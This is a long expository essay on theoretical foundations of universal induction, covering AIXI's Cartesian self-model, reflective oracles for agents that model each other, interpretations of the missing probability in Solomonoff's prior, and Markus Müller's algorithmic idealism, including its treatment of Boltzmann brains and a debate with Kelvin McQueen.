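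The AIXI formula also treats the agent as separate from the world, so nothing in the environment can alter the reasoning that turns observations into actions. Rob Bensinger, who shares Yudkowsky's criticisms of AIXI, calls this design Cartesian, after René Descartes's view that the mind is distinct from the body. Suppose AIXI controls a robot that has never been damaged, and considers dropping an anvil on the robot's head. Some programs predict that AIXI's observations will then end, but Bensinger argues that these programs need an extra instruction. If that instruction takes 20 bits, such a program starts out about a million times less probable than one that predicts more observations. Both programs fit AIXI's past observations equally well until the anvil falls, so their relative odds stay the same.

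In the dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger considers some repairs. Programmers could punish the robot whenever it approaches something dangerous. But it would learn what the programmers punish rather than what destroys robots, and might expect to be safe when nobody is near the punishment button. They could also add a special symbol for death, but since AIXI has never observed that symbol, simpler programs will keep predicting the familiar symbols. Bensinger thinks a better agent would need "bridge hypotheses" about how its reasoning and experience depend on its hardware.

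He contrasts AIXI with people, who can learn that they are mortal without dying. Anna has seen other people die and believes that she is like them. AIXI could model a human brain just as well, but it has no hypothesis in which it is the same kind of thing. Even if two identical AIXIs met, neither could draw direct conclusions about itself from observing the other.

An anonymous specialist on AIXI replied that there is no real difference between having no more observations and receiving the observation "nothing" forever, with some fixed reward. AIXI considers that possibility, like every other computable one. It may not know what an anvil does until it has tried one, but any learner can be ignorant in this way. AIXI can also handle changes to the robot's hardware, as long as their effects are computable. For example, one of the environments it considers is one where a fault after cycle 718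 makes the left arm move whenever AIXI chooses to move the right. The specialist granted that AIXI can't fully understand its own workings, but doubted that people can fully understand theirs.

The reply seems right about the robot's body. A defender could even use Bensinger's argument about simplicity against him. If AIXI has watched anvils crush a hundred other robots, the shortest program for the world probably predicts that an anvil will crush any robot under it, and an exception for AIXI's own robot would take extra bits. Bensinger answers that some simpler program will always match the same past observations and then depart from physics. Neither side has shown which program is shorter, and this may depend on the universal machine. But the reply does not address the point about other minds. Although AIXI can consider worlds in which its choices have no effect, it cannot consider a world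 that contains the reasoning that produced those choices.

### Agents that can model each other

This gap matters most when two such agents meet. A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the policies that the other agents follow. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that agents in an infinitely repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium if their priors contain a grain of truth and they respond optimally to their beliefs. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing policy alone.

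*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, Anna and Bea each earn more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose each considers only policies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other defects, then defect forever", including the policy that never defects first. Anna's best response is to cooperate until she thinks Bea is likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect forever. That policy is also on the list, so each prior contains a grain of truth. But if we add "cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move", the best response to the expanded list is not on it. AIXI has the same problem, because the best response to all computable policies is not computable.

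The solution uses an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions that no program can answer in general. A reflective oracle O takes a program T and a number p, and answers 1 if T prints 1 with probability greater than p. The program may consult the same oracle while it runs. The rules are

$$P(T \text{ prints } 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,p)=1, \qquad P(T \text{ prints } 0) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,p)=0$$

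A program could try to force a contradiction by asking the oracle whether the program itself will print 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then printing 0 if the answer is 1 and 1 if the answer is 0. If the oracle always answers 1, the program always prints 0, which breaks the second rule. If the oracle always answers 0, the program always prints 1, which breaks the first. But if the oracle answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, the program prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so neither rule applies and there is no contradiction.

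With such an oracle, Leike and colleagues define a list of policies that contains every computable policy and the best responses to beliefs about the list. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that an agent using the corresponding list of environments can consider worlds that contain other Bayesian agents as powerful as itself. One of these oracles is limit-computable, like Solomonoff's predictions.

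The agents can start with different weights, but they all consult the same oracle, and the construction defines the list relative to it. An objectivist might say they can reason about each other as equals only because they share a standard. Even so, Leike and colleagues point out that a grain of truth doesn't make Bayesian agents explore an unknown environment enough.

Researchers have since applied the method to an agent's beliefs about itself. Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI, predicts its own future actions using a mixture of policies, which works only if the mixture includes its own policy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct a self-predictive agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. But according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Self-AIXI still doesn't treat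 itself as part of the environment. Its model of the world doesn't include its model of itself, so Bensinger's complaint still applies.

### Probability that goes missing

Some hypotheses that Solomonoff induction does cover are hard to interpret. Levin's list had to include programs that stop printing, so some of the probability for the next bit is left unassigned, and it is unclear what this missing probability means.

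*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) interprets the missing probability as a chance of death. It proves that a reward-maximizing agent will act as if it might enter a state with zero reward forever, although the definition doesn't explicitly assign that reward. An agent whose rewards are all negative would therefore prefer to die.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example with positive rewards. A safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 1/2 chance that everything ends before the agent receives the reward. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or 1. Always choosing the risky action is worth 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + …, or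 2/3, so the agent should choose the safe one.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They think it is just as natural to read this probability as total ignorance about what comes next. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, one for each way of sharing out the missing probability. To get a single value from this set, they use the Choquet integral, which in simple cases assigns the missing probability to the worst outcome still possible. Solomonoff suggested a third approach, which is to ignore the programs that have stopped and scale up the rest.

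Suppose a learner gives 0.5 to the next bit being 1 and 0.3 to its being 0, with 0.2 missing. A 1 is worth 10 to the learner, a 0 is worth 4, and death is worth nothing:

| Treatment of the missing 0.2 | Probability that the next bit is 1 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of death | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Total ignorance | Anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 | 7.0 |
| Ignored, with the rest scaled up | 0.625 | 7.75 |

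If the worst possible bit were also worth nothing, the first two treatments would give the same value. The definition of Solomonoff's prior doesn't settle which treatment is right. Sterkenburg doubts that the missing probability represents anything. If the framework is universal because we can encode any prediction problem in bits, he asks, why not encode the end of the universe in bits too? He sees the missing probability mainly as something we accept in order to have a list that includes its own mixture. The ignorance reading seems more modest than the death reading, but it gives up the assumption that a learner's beliefs are a single probability distribution.

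### A large class instead of all situations

The commenter's conclusion needs much less than a proper class. Laws that hold for everyone are a special case if some situations have them and others don't, and two versions of the Minecraft server are enough to show this. This part of the argument therefore still holds if we consider only Solomonoff's countable list.

But the commenter also claims that the formalisms cover everything people are right to call objective, and more. If the digits of some constant of nature were those of Omega, physicists everywhere would measure the same digits, so the constant would be as objective as any other. Yet a Solomonoff learner could do little better than guess them. So the formalism could leave out some objective laws, while including laws that treat people differently.

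Calling objective laws a special case does not mean that they are rare or improbable. We can't say how probable they are across the whole of epistemic space, because there is no probability distribution over it. Solomonoff's prior can even favour uniform laws, as it did on the server.

The commenter could answer that the claim was about the situations themselves, whether or not any formalism can represent them. But the commenter began by assuming that Bayesian updating, Solomonoff induction and AIXI are correct in general, and under this answer those formalisms can't justify the argument's generality.

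## Can a shared physical world be derived from first-person induction?

Hutter thought that if the shortest program for one person's record contains a whole universe, this could be evidence that the universe is real. The physicist Markus Müller draws a different conclusion. In his theory, algorithmic idealism, what happens to a person next depends only on her current state, and a version of Solomonoff's universal prior gives the probabilities. The theory doesn't assume a physical world, but Müller tries to prove that people will seem to live in one and will usually agree about it.

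*Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2025) introduces its theory with a story about a dying patient who has paid a company to scan her brain and run it as a computer simulation. She asks her doctor whether she will really wake up there. The doctor replies that there is a human being now and there will be a running computer later, so she has nothing to be uncertain about. Asking the simulated patient can't settle the question, because she will claim to have woken up whether or not it is true. Unlike Lewis's two gods, who knew every fact about their world except which of its inhabitants they were, the patient knows who and where she is but still doesn't know what to expect. Müller thinks her question has an answer, and he wants a single theory that covers both her case and ordinary life.

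### A person as a pattern

Algorithmic idealism has two postulates. The first identifies a person at any given moment with an abstract pattern, which Müller calls a self state. This pattern includes all her present experiences and memories, conscious or not. A self state need not be conscious, so a patient under anaesthetic is still in one, and the theory also applies to insects, hard discs and planets.

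Müller thinks of a mind as a pattern that fundamentally has no location. Many philosophers also think of minds as patterns, but they usually mean a pattern in a particular brain at a particular place. Hutter's complete theory likewise gives the observer a location, which takes extra bits to specify. In Müller's view, if two brains in distant galaxies had exactly the same pattern, it would make no sense for the person to wonder which brain was hers.

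The second postulate is a law about how one self state follows another. If a person is in state x now, she will be in some other state next, and which one is, for her, a matter of chance. The chance of each state is the probability that a universal method of induction would give it, starting from a full description of x. In Müller's theory nothing else determines these chances, whereas we normally use induction to estimate chances that something else determines.

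These chances are objective, although they concern only one person's future. *Law without law* (Müller, 2019) gives the example of an insect crawling across the edge of a table. The insect has a large chance of falling next, even if it is too simple to have beliefs. The theory therefore isn't a form of permissivism, which is about the priors a rational person may hold. Nor is it a theory of belief. If it were, an unknown physical world would still determine what happens to the patient, and Müller denies that such a world exists at the fundamental level.

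Müller's view of chance resembles Lewis's in that a person who knew her self state ought to match her confidence in each next state to its chance of occurring. But Lewis's chances were features of a shared world, and other people could check them by counting outcomes, whereas Müller's are private, since no outsider can record whether the patient woke up in the simulation.

### The bit model

The postulates leave open what self states are mathematically and which method of induction to use. Müller fills in both with what he calls the bit model. A self state is a finite string of bits, and each step adds one bit to the end. If the string is now x, the chance that the next bit is b is

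$$P(b \mid x) = \frac{P(xb)}{P(x)}$$

P is the universal prior, except that Müller, like Solomonoff, ignores programs that stop printing after x and scales up the weights of the rest.

With this correction, another bit always follows. A meteorite may kill Bob in the world Alice sees, but Bob's own sequence of states continues, and Müller can't say what Bob would experience. The bit model also rules out forgetting, because every string contains all the earlier ones. Müller considers this unrealistic and is working on a replacement for the model.

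The choice of universal machine is a more basic problem. Müller had already shown that one promising way to find a natural machine fails. He now allows any universal machine, as long as we use the same one throughout, and counts something as a prediction only if it holds for every machine. Machines A and B gave different predictions for the bit after ten zeros, so the theory makes no prediction about that bit.

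Müller defends this with an imaginary conversation between physicists. A follower of Newton complains that quantum theory gives only probabilities for what a particle will do. The quantum physicist answers that nature doesn't contain enough structure to fix the outcome. When she later complains that algorithmic idealism gives only a set of probability distributions, its proponent answers that nature doesn't contain enough structure to fix the probabilities either.

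Accepting every machine also makes the labels on the bits irrelevant. Müller proves that the whole set of priors stays the same if we recode the strings by any reversible computable rule that preserves the order in which the bits arrive. Swapping all the 0s and 1s is one such rule. Flipping every bit after the tenth is another, and it turns machine A into machine B. So in this theory, "green" and "grue" differ only in labelling.

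Some claims hold on every universal machine. Suppose a program can check after each bit whether the string has some property, such as consisting of at least 90 per cent 1s, and a string with the property can always be extended without losing it. Müller proves that the longer a string has had the property, the closer the chance of losing it at the next step gets to zero. The sum of these chances is also finite. But a string can fit two regularities that disagree about a later bit. Müller expects the simpler one to establish itself much sooner, but for any particular bit, some universal machine gives the other regularity's prediction a higher probability.

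### How a world appears

The central theorem is about what happens to a single self state in the long run. Let μ be any random process whose probabilities a program can calculate, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Then with a chance of at least 2^(-K(μ)),

$$P(b \mid x_1 \ldots x_n) - \mu(b \mid x_1 \ldots x_n) \to 0 \quad\text{as } n \to \infty$$

There is some chance that the person's future will come to look exactly as if μ were producing it. If the program for μ is 20 bits long, that chance is at least about one in a million.

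The proof starts from Solomonoff's convergence theorem, which guarantees that if μ produces an infinite sequence, the sequence belongs with probability 1 to the set on which P's predictions approach μ's. Because the universal prior P dominates μ, P gives this same set a probability of at least 2^(-K(μ)). Müller calls the result "inverse Solomonoff induction" because P produces the bits and μ becomes a good way to predict them, whereas ordinarily μ produces the bits and a learner uses P to predict them.

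Müller thinks a short program for μ has most of the features we expect of an external world. It starts in a simple state, as our universe seems to have done at the Big Bang, and becomes more complicated as it runs. It uses random bits, so its laws are probabilistic. It also contains much more than the person's self state, so it has to pick that state out from everything else, as Hutter's second program did. Alice can explain a pain in her foot by a falling brick, and the fact that bricks aren't fundamental gives her no good reason to ignore the next one. In Müller's view, though, the program is only a mathematical object, and nothing has to run it.

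The theorem sets no limit on how long any of this takes. Müller illustrates this with a string of n ones. The chance that a 0 comes next is roughly 2^(-K(n)), where K(n) is the number of bits needed to describe n. For most n this is about 1/n, but some enormous numbers have short descriptions. For example, 10^100 has 333 binary digits, but a program might specify it in 30 bits. After a string of 10^100 ones, the chance of a 0 would then be around one in a billion, far larger than 1/n.

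Müller also doesn't know whether every self state is certain to settle into some computable process. He has proved only that each process has a positive chance, and from then on he assumes that the self state will settle into one of them. The theorem also guarantees a higher chance to simpler worlds, so "1s forever" gets a much higher guaranteed chance than our physics, which is much more complex. Müller could answer that anyone who remembers a life on Earth has already had experiences that rule this out. In that case the theorem better explains why a lawful life tends to stay lawful than why anyone has such a rich life in the first place.

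### Why Alice and Bob usually agree

Suppose that Alice's experience has settled down in this way, and that her world contains Bob. She can treat the information in Bob's brain as a string of bits that grows over time. Her world gives probabilities for how that string will continue, which Müller writes as P_3rd. But the string is also a self state, so the theory also assigns probabilities to what Bob will experience, which Müller writes as P_1st. If Alice is almost sure to see Bob watching the sunrise tomorrow, will Bob almost certainly see it?

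In ordinary physics there is only one probability here, so the question hardly arises. Müller has to prove that the two agree. He makes three assumptions:

1. A computable rule picks out Bob's string from the rest of Alice's world.
2. The string never loses or changes a bit, so Bob lives forever and forgets nothing.
3. It never stops growing.

Under these assumptions, P_3rd is computable. Solomonoff's ordinary theorem then implies that as Bob's string z gets longer,

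$$P_{\text{1st}}(y \mid z_1 \ldots z_n) - P_{\text{3rd}}(y \mid z_1 \ldots z_n) \to 0$$

with probability 1 according to P_3rd. Here y stands for the next few bits of Bob's string.

Müller's theorem resembles that of Blackwell and Dubins, in which people with different priors come to agree as they see the same evidence. Müller points out that those people live in one world from the start and differ only in their beliefs. In his theorem the two quantities are chances, and for Alice and Bob, sharing a world means that these chances agree. The guarantee is one-sided because the probability 1 comes from Alice's world.

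The agreement can fail if Bob's state is too simple. Suppose it takes 20,000 bits to describe Alice's world and Bob's place in it, but only 100 bits to describe Bob's state. A program of little more than 100 bits could print that state and then continue in a completely different way. It would have far more weight than the program for Alice's world, so Bob's future need not be the one Alice sees. Müller first called such a Bob a "probabilistic zombie" but now prefers "probabilistic changeling", because such a Bob may be as conscious as anyone else. Müller's argument that Bob's state must be complex enough is informal, and he thinks the people we normally meet are complex enough.

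In one of Müller's examples, a computer simulates a simple world in which a being called Charlie has evolved. The computer's owner then puts a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to Charlie's house. The Charlie on the screen is astonished, but according to the theory Charlie will probably experience an ordinary day without a rabbit, because nothing in Charlie's self state pointed to one. For similar reasons, Müller claims that switching off a simulation that nobody has interfered with is more like stopping a film, and doesn't kill anyone inside it.

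Müller denies that his theory is solipsism, the view that only one mind exists, because every possible self state exists in it as a mathematical pattern and the theory has no way to count observers. That answers the charge of solipsism, but the theorem about Bob assumes that he is already in Alice's world. It shows that if she meets someone sufficiently complex, his experiences will probably match what she sees. It doesn't show that her world must contain anyone else. The derivation of a shared world therefore works only under these conditions, and it is exact only for people who live forever.

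### The argument from Boltzmann brains

McQueen and Müller (2026) examine the theory in *Realism about the external world*, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree write a paper together. Kelvin McQueen, a philosopher at Chapman University, is a realist in the sense that he believes we all inhabit an external physical world. The two agreed in advance that the project would succeed if McQueen conceded that the theory had a new answer to an objection, or if Müller conceded that the theory needed new ideas or revisions.

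In the joint paper, Müller argues for the theory from a problem in cosmology. If the universe lasts long enough, random motions of matter will occasionally assemble a brain with exactly the memories of someone who grew up on Earth. Physicists call this a Boltzmann brain. Most would fall apart at once, but some would last long enough to notice chaos around them. In some models of the universe, Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary people, so it may seem that each of us is probably one. But if we are, our memories of learning physics are false, and we have no reason to trust the physics that led us to this conclusion. Some cosmologists therefore reject any model that predicts too many Boltzmann brains.

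Müller considers a universe that contains one Bob on a planet and 10^90 Boltzmann brains in exactly the same state. Simple counting gives odds of 10^90 to 1 that Bob's next experience will be chaotic. Müller replies that Bob is his self state, which all of these brains represent. McQueen and Müller compare the mistake of asking which brain is Bob to asking whether the number five is the fingers on your left hand or those on your right. Bob can still ask whether his next experience will be ordinary or chaotic, and the answer depends on the weights of programs.

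As a made-up example, suppose Bob's record is 50,000 bits long. A program for his planet that also locates him is 1,000 bits long, and the random events in his life give his exact record a probability of 2^(-9,000).

| Program | Length in bits | Probability it gives Bob's record | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow Bob on his planet | 1,000 | 2^(-9,000) | 2^(-10,000) |
| Follow the first brain that chance produces | 1,000 | 2^(-50,000) | 2^(-51,000) |
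| Search for a chance copy of Bob's record | 10,060 | 1 | 2^(-10,060) |

The second program could produce any record, so it hardly ever produces Bob's. The third always does, but it has to contain a description of the record, which takes about 10,000 bits, plus perhaps 60 more for the search. Müller uses both kinds of program to argue that Boltzmann brains are changelings. With these numbers, the odds in favour of an ordinary next experience are about a billion billion (2^60) to 1. The calculation doesn't use the number of Boltzmann brains, so Müller concludes that cosmologists can't use that number to reject a model.

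The margin depends on the 60 bits for the search, which depend on the machine. On a machine with a built-in instruction for finding chance copies of Bob, chaos could be more probable, so the claim about Bob's very next experience doesn't strictly hold for every machine. McQueen and Müller compare the theory's predictions with approximations in physics that work when some quantity is small, although nobody has defined exactly how small. This standard is reasonable for very long records. It also makes the prediction about Boltzmann brains about as secure as the prediction that the Sun will rise tomorrow, which can also fail on a badly chosen machine.

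### What are the chances chances of?

McQueen first objects that the theory doesn't explain what its chances apply to. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between two views of the self. On the Ego Theory, a self is a basic thing, rather like a soul, while on the Bundle Theory it is only a series of mental states with the right connections between them.

If selves are basic, they must jump from one self state to another. There would then be a definite number of selves, but Müller's treatment of Boltzmann brains relies on there being no such number. Some states would also have no self in them. Suppose Alice is talking to her brother and his self makes an unlikely jump to a chaotic state. It is hard to say who would be left talking to her. Or suppose surgeons separate the halves of a patient's brain and put each in its own body. The theory gives the patient about a 0.5 chance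 of becoming each one. If a single self jumps into one half, the other half would have no self, and no test could reveal which half that was.

If selves are only bundles of states, something has to connect the states. In Parfit's theory this is partly the continuity of a body in space and time, but Müller's patterns aren't in space or time. McQueen doesn't think that their contents can connect them either. The present state could be followed by a state of reading the next sentence of a paper, rereading the last one, or throwing the paper away. If we said that a self follows the most probable path, nothing improbable could ever happen to anyone, and the divided patient would have no most probable path.

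Müller replies that his theory has no fundamental self, which he regards as an advantage. Suppose Alice is copied into two people, then each copy is copied again, and so on for ten rounds. At the end, 1,024 people remember being Alice. If their self states are conscious, they are all equally conscious. Before the experiment, Alice has some chance of becoming each of them, but afterwards no outside observer can find a fact about which of them she became. A few will have had experiences so improbable that they reject the theory, just as a lottery winner may find it hard to believe that winning is unlikely. Müller says that Alice was very unlikely to end up as one of these few.

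He adds that quantum theory has a similar gap. Physicists disagree about what its probabilities mean, yet they use them successfully. In the same way, he takes the question "what will happen to me next?" as basic and doesn't try to define "me".

McQueen's argument seems stronger here. If all 1,024 people are equally Alice's successors, we need to know in what sense she ends up as one of them, and Müller's remark about the unlucky few assumes that she does. The comparison with quantum theory is also of limited help, because physicists can repeat an experiment many times and compare the results with the predicted frequencies, even if they disagree about what a probability is. McQueen and Müller both acknowledge that this is generally impossible for private chances, and Müller accepts that he has to develop the interpretation of these chances further.

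### What a self state contains

McQueen's second objection is to the Boltzmann brain argument's assumption that a Boltzmann brain can start in the same state as an ordinary person, so that a sudden change to chaos is surprising. But a self state contains more than conscious experience. Someone in dreamless sleep has a state rich enough to make waking up likely, and the insect's nervous system may register the table's edge without the insect being aware of it. The outer layers of a Boltzmann brain could likewise carry traces of the heat and radiation around it. Disintegration would then be predictable, and the theory should give it a high chance. Müller could stipulate that the state leaves out these traces, but McQueen thinks this would be an arbitrary way to save the argument.

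Müller answers that, for thermodynamic reasons, almost all Boltzmann brains that share a given self state are as disordered as that state allows. In such a system, one part carries almost no information about another, so the brain contains almost no information about its surroundings. An ordinary brain contains a lot, because it and its environment have affected each other for years. For a Boltzmann brain, the next bits are therefore unrelated to the earlier ones, and no program can use the old bits to compress the new ones.

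He admits that this is an intuition rather than the full technical argument. There are so many possible chaotic experiences that chaos could be likely even if each one has only a tiny chance. The likelihood of chaos depends on whether some short program makes both the past and the chaotic future typical. In the table, the program that comes closest needs 60 extra bits.

Müller also divides the self state into a conscious part and an unconscious part. Sometimes the unconscious part contains information that would completely change a person's expectations, as it might for a brain in a vat that believes it has a normal life. He grants that McQueen would be right about any Boltzmann brain whose unconscious part reflected its surroundings, but he argues that this is true of at most a tiny minority of them.

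This is a good answer to cosmologists who argue from the number of Boltzmann brains, because it shows that even the count doesn't support them in the way McQueen suggests. But in Müller's theory, the number of brains is irrelevant to what anyone should expect. A person who knows only the conscious part of her state needs to know how probable the various unconscious parts are, and a claim about "most Boltzmann brains" is about numbers, not probabilities. McQueen and Müller list this as the second point that needs more work, because earlier accounts of the theory had not explained how people should predict their experiences when they can't know their whole self state.

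The discussion did clear up one misunderstanding among critics, who had complained that the theory predicts a boring life because it favours whatever induction predicts. Very simple rules can produce surprising behaviour, as in some cellular automata (grids of cells that change according to fixed rules). A person who doesn't know the rules, or her own full state, will often be surprised by a future that was highly probable.

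McQueen and Müller call the collaboration a success because Müller conceded that the two points require new work. They also agree that neither point forces Müller to change the postulates. McQueen doesn't say that the replies convinced him, and the paper leaves readers to decide whether the theory has met his objections.

### Idealism and realism with the same mathematics

McQueen objects to the claims that a person is a pattern without a location and that the probabilities from universal induction are the chances of what happens to her, but he does not dispute the theorems. Solomonoff induction includes neither claim. Its convergence theorem assumes that some process μ produces the observations, and a realist can say that μ describes how the physical world affects the observer. Müller uses P in place of μ, and his result then follows from the same domination inequality. So the mathematics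 is neutral between the two views, and each side has to add its own account of where the observations come from.

Experience doesn't favour either account much. Müller counts the appearance of a simple, computable world as evidence for his theory. But a realist also expects to see a world, and if she gives simpler worlds more weight, as Hutter does, she expects its laws to be simple. Müller designed his theory to agree with physics in ordinary experiments, and argues that it does if the laws of physics are computable. The two views can differ about what copied people and simulated patients will experience, which nobody else can check.

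Even Boltzmann brains don't force a realist to become an idealist. Müller points out that the rule that she should consider herself equally likely to be any of the brains in her state is an addition to physics. She could reject this rule and use the universal prior to predict what she will see next. She would then expect an ordinary day, as Müller does. If she were a Boltzmann brain, her expectation would be reasonable but probably false, because the matter around her would determine what happened. Müller denies that there is any fact about which brain she is, so for him her chance of seeing chaos is low and doesn't depend on how many such brains there are.
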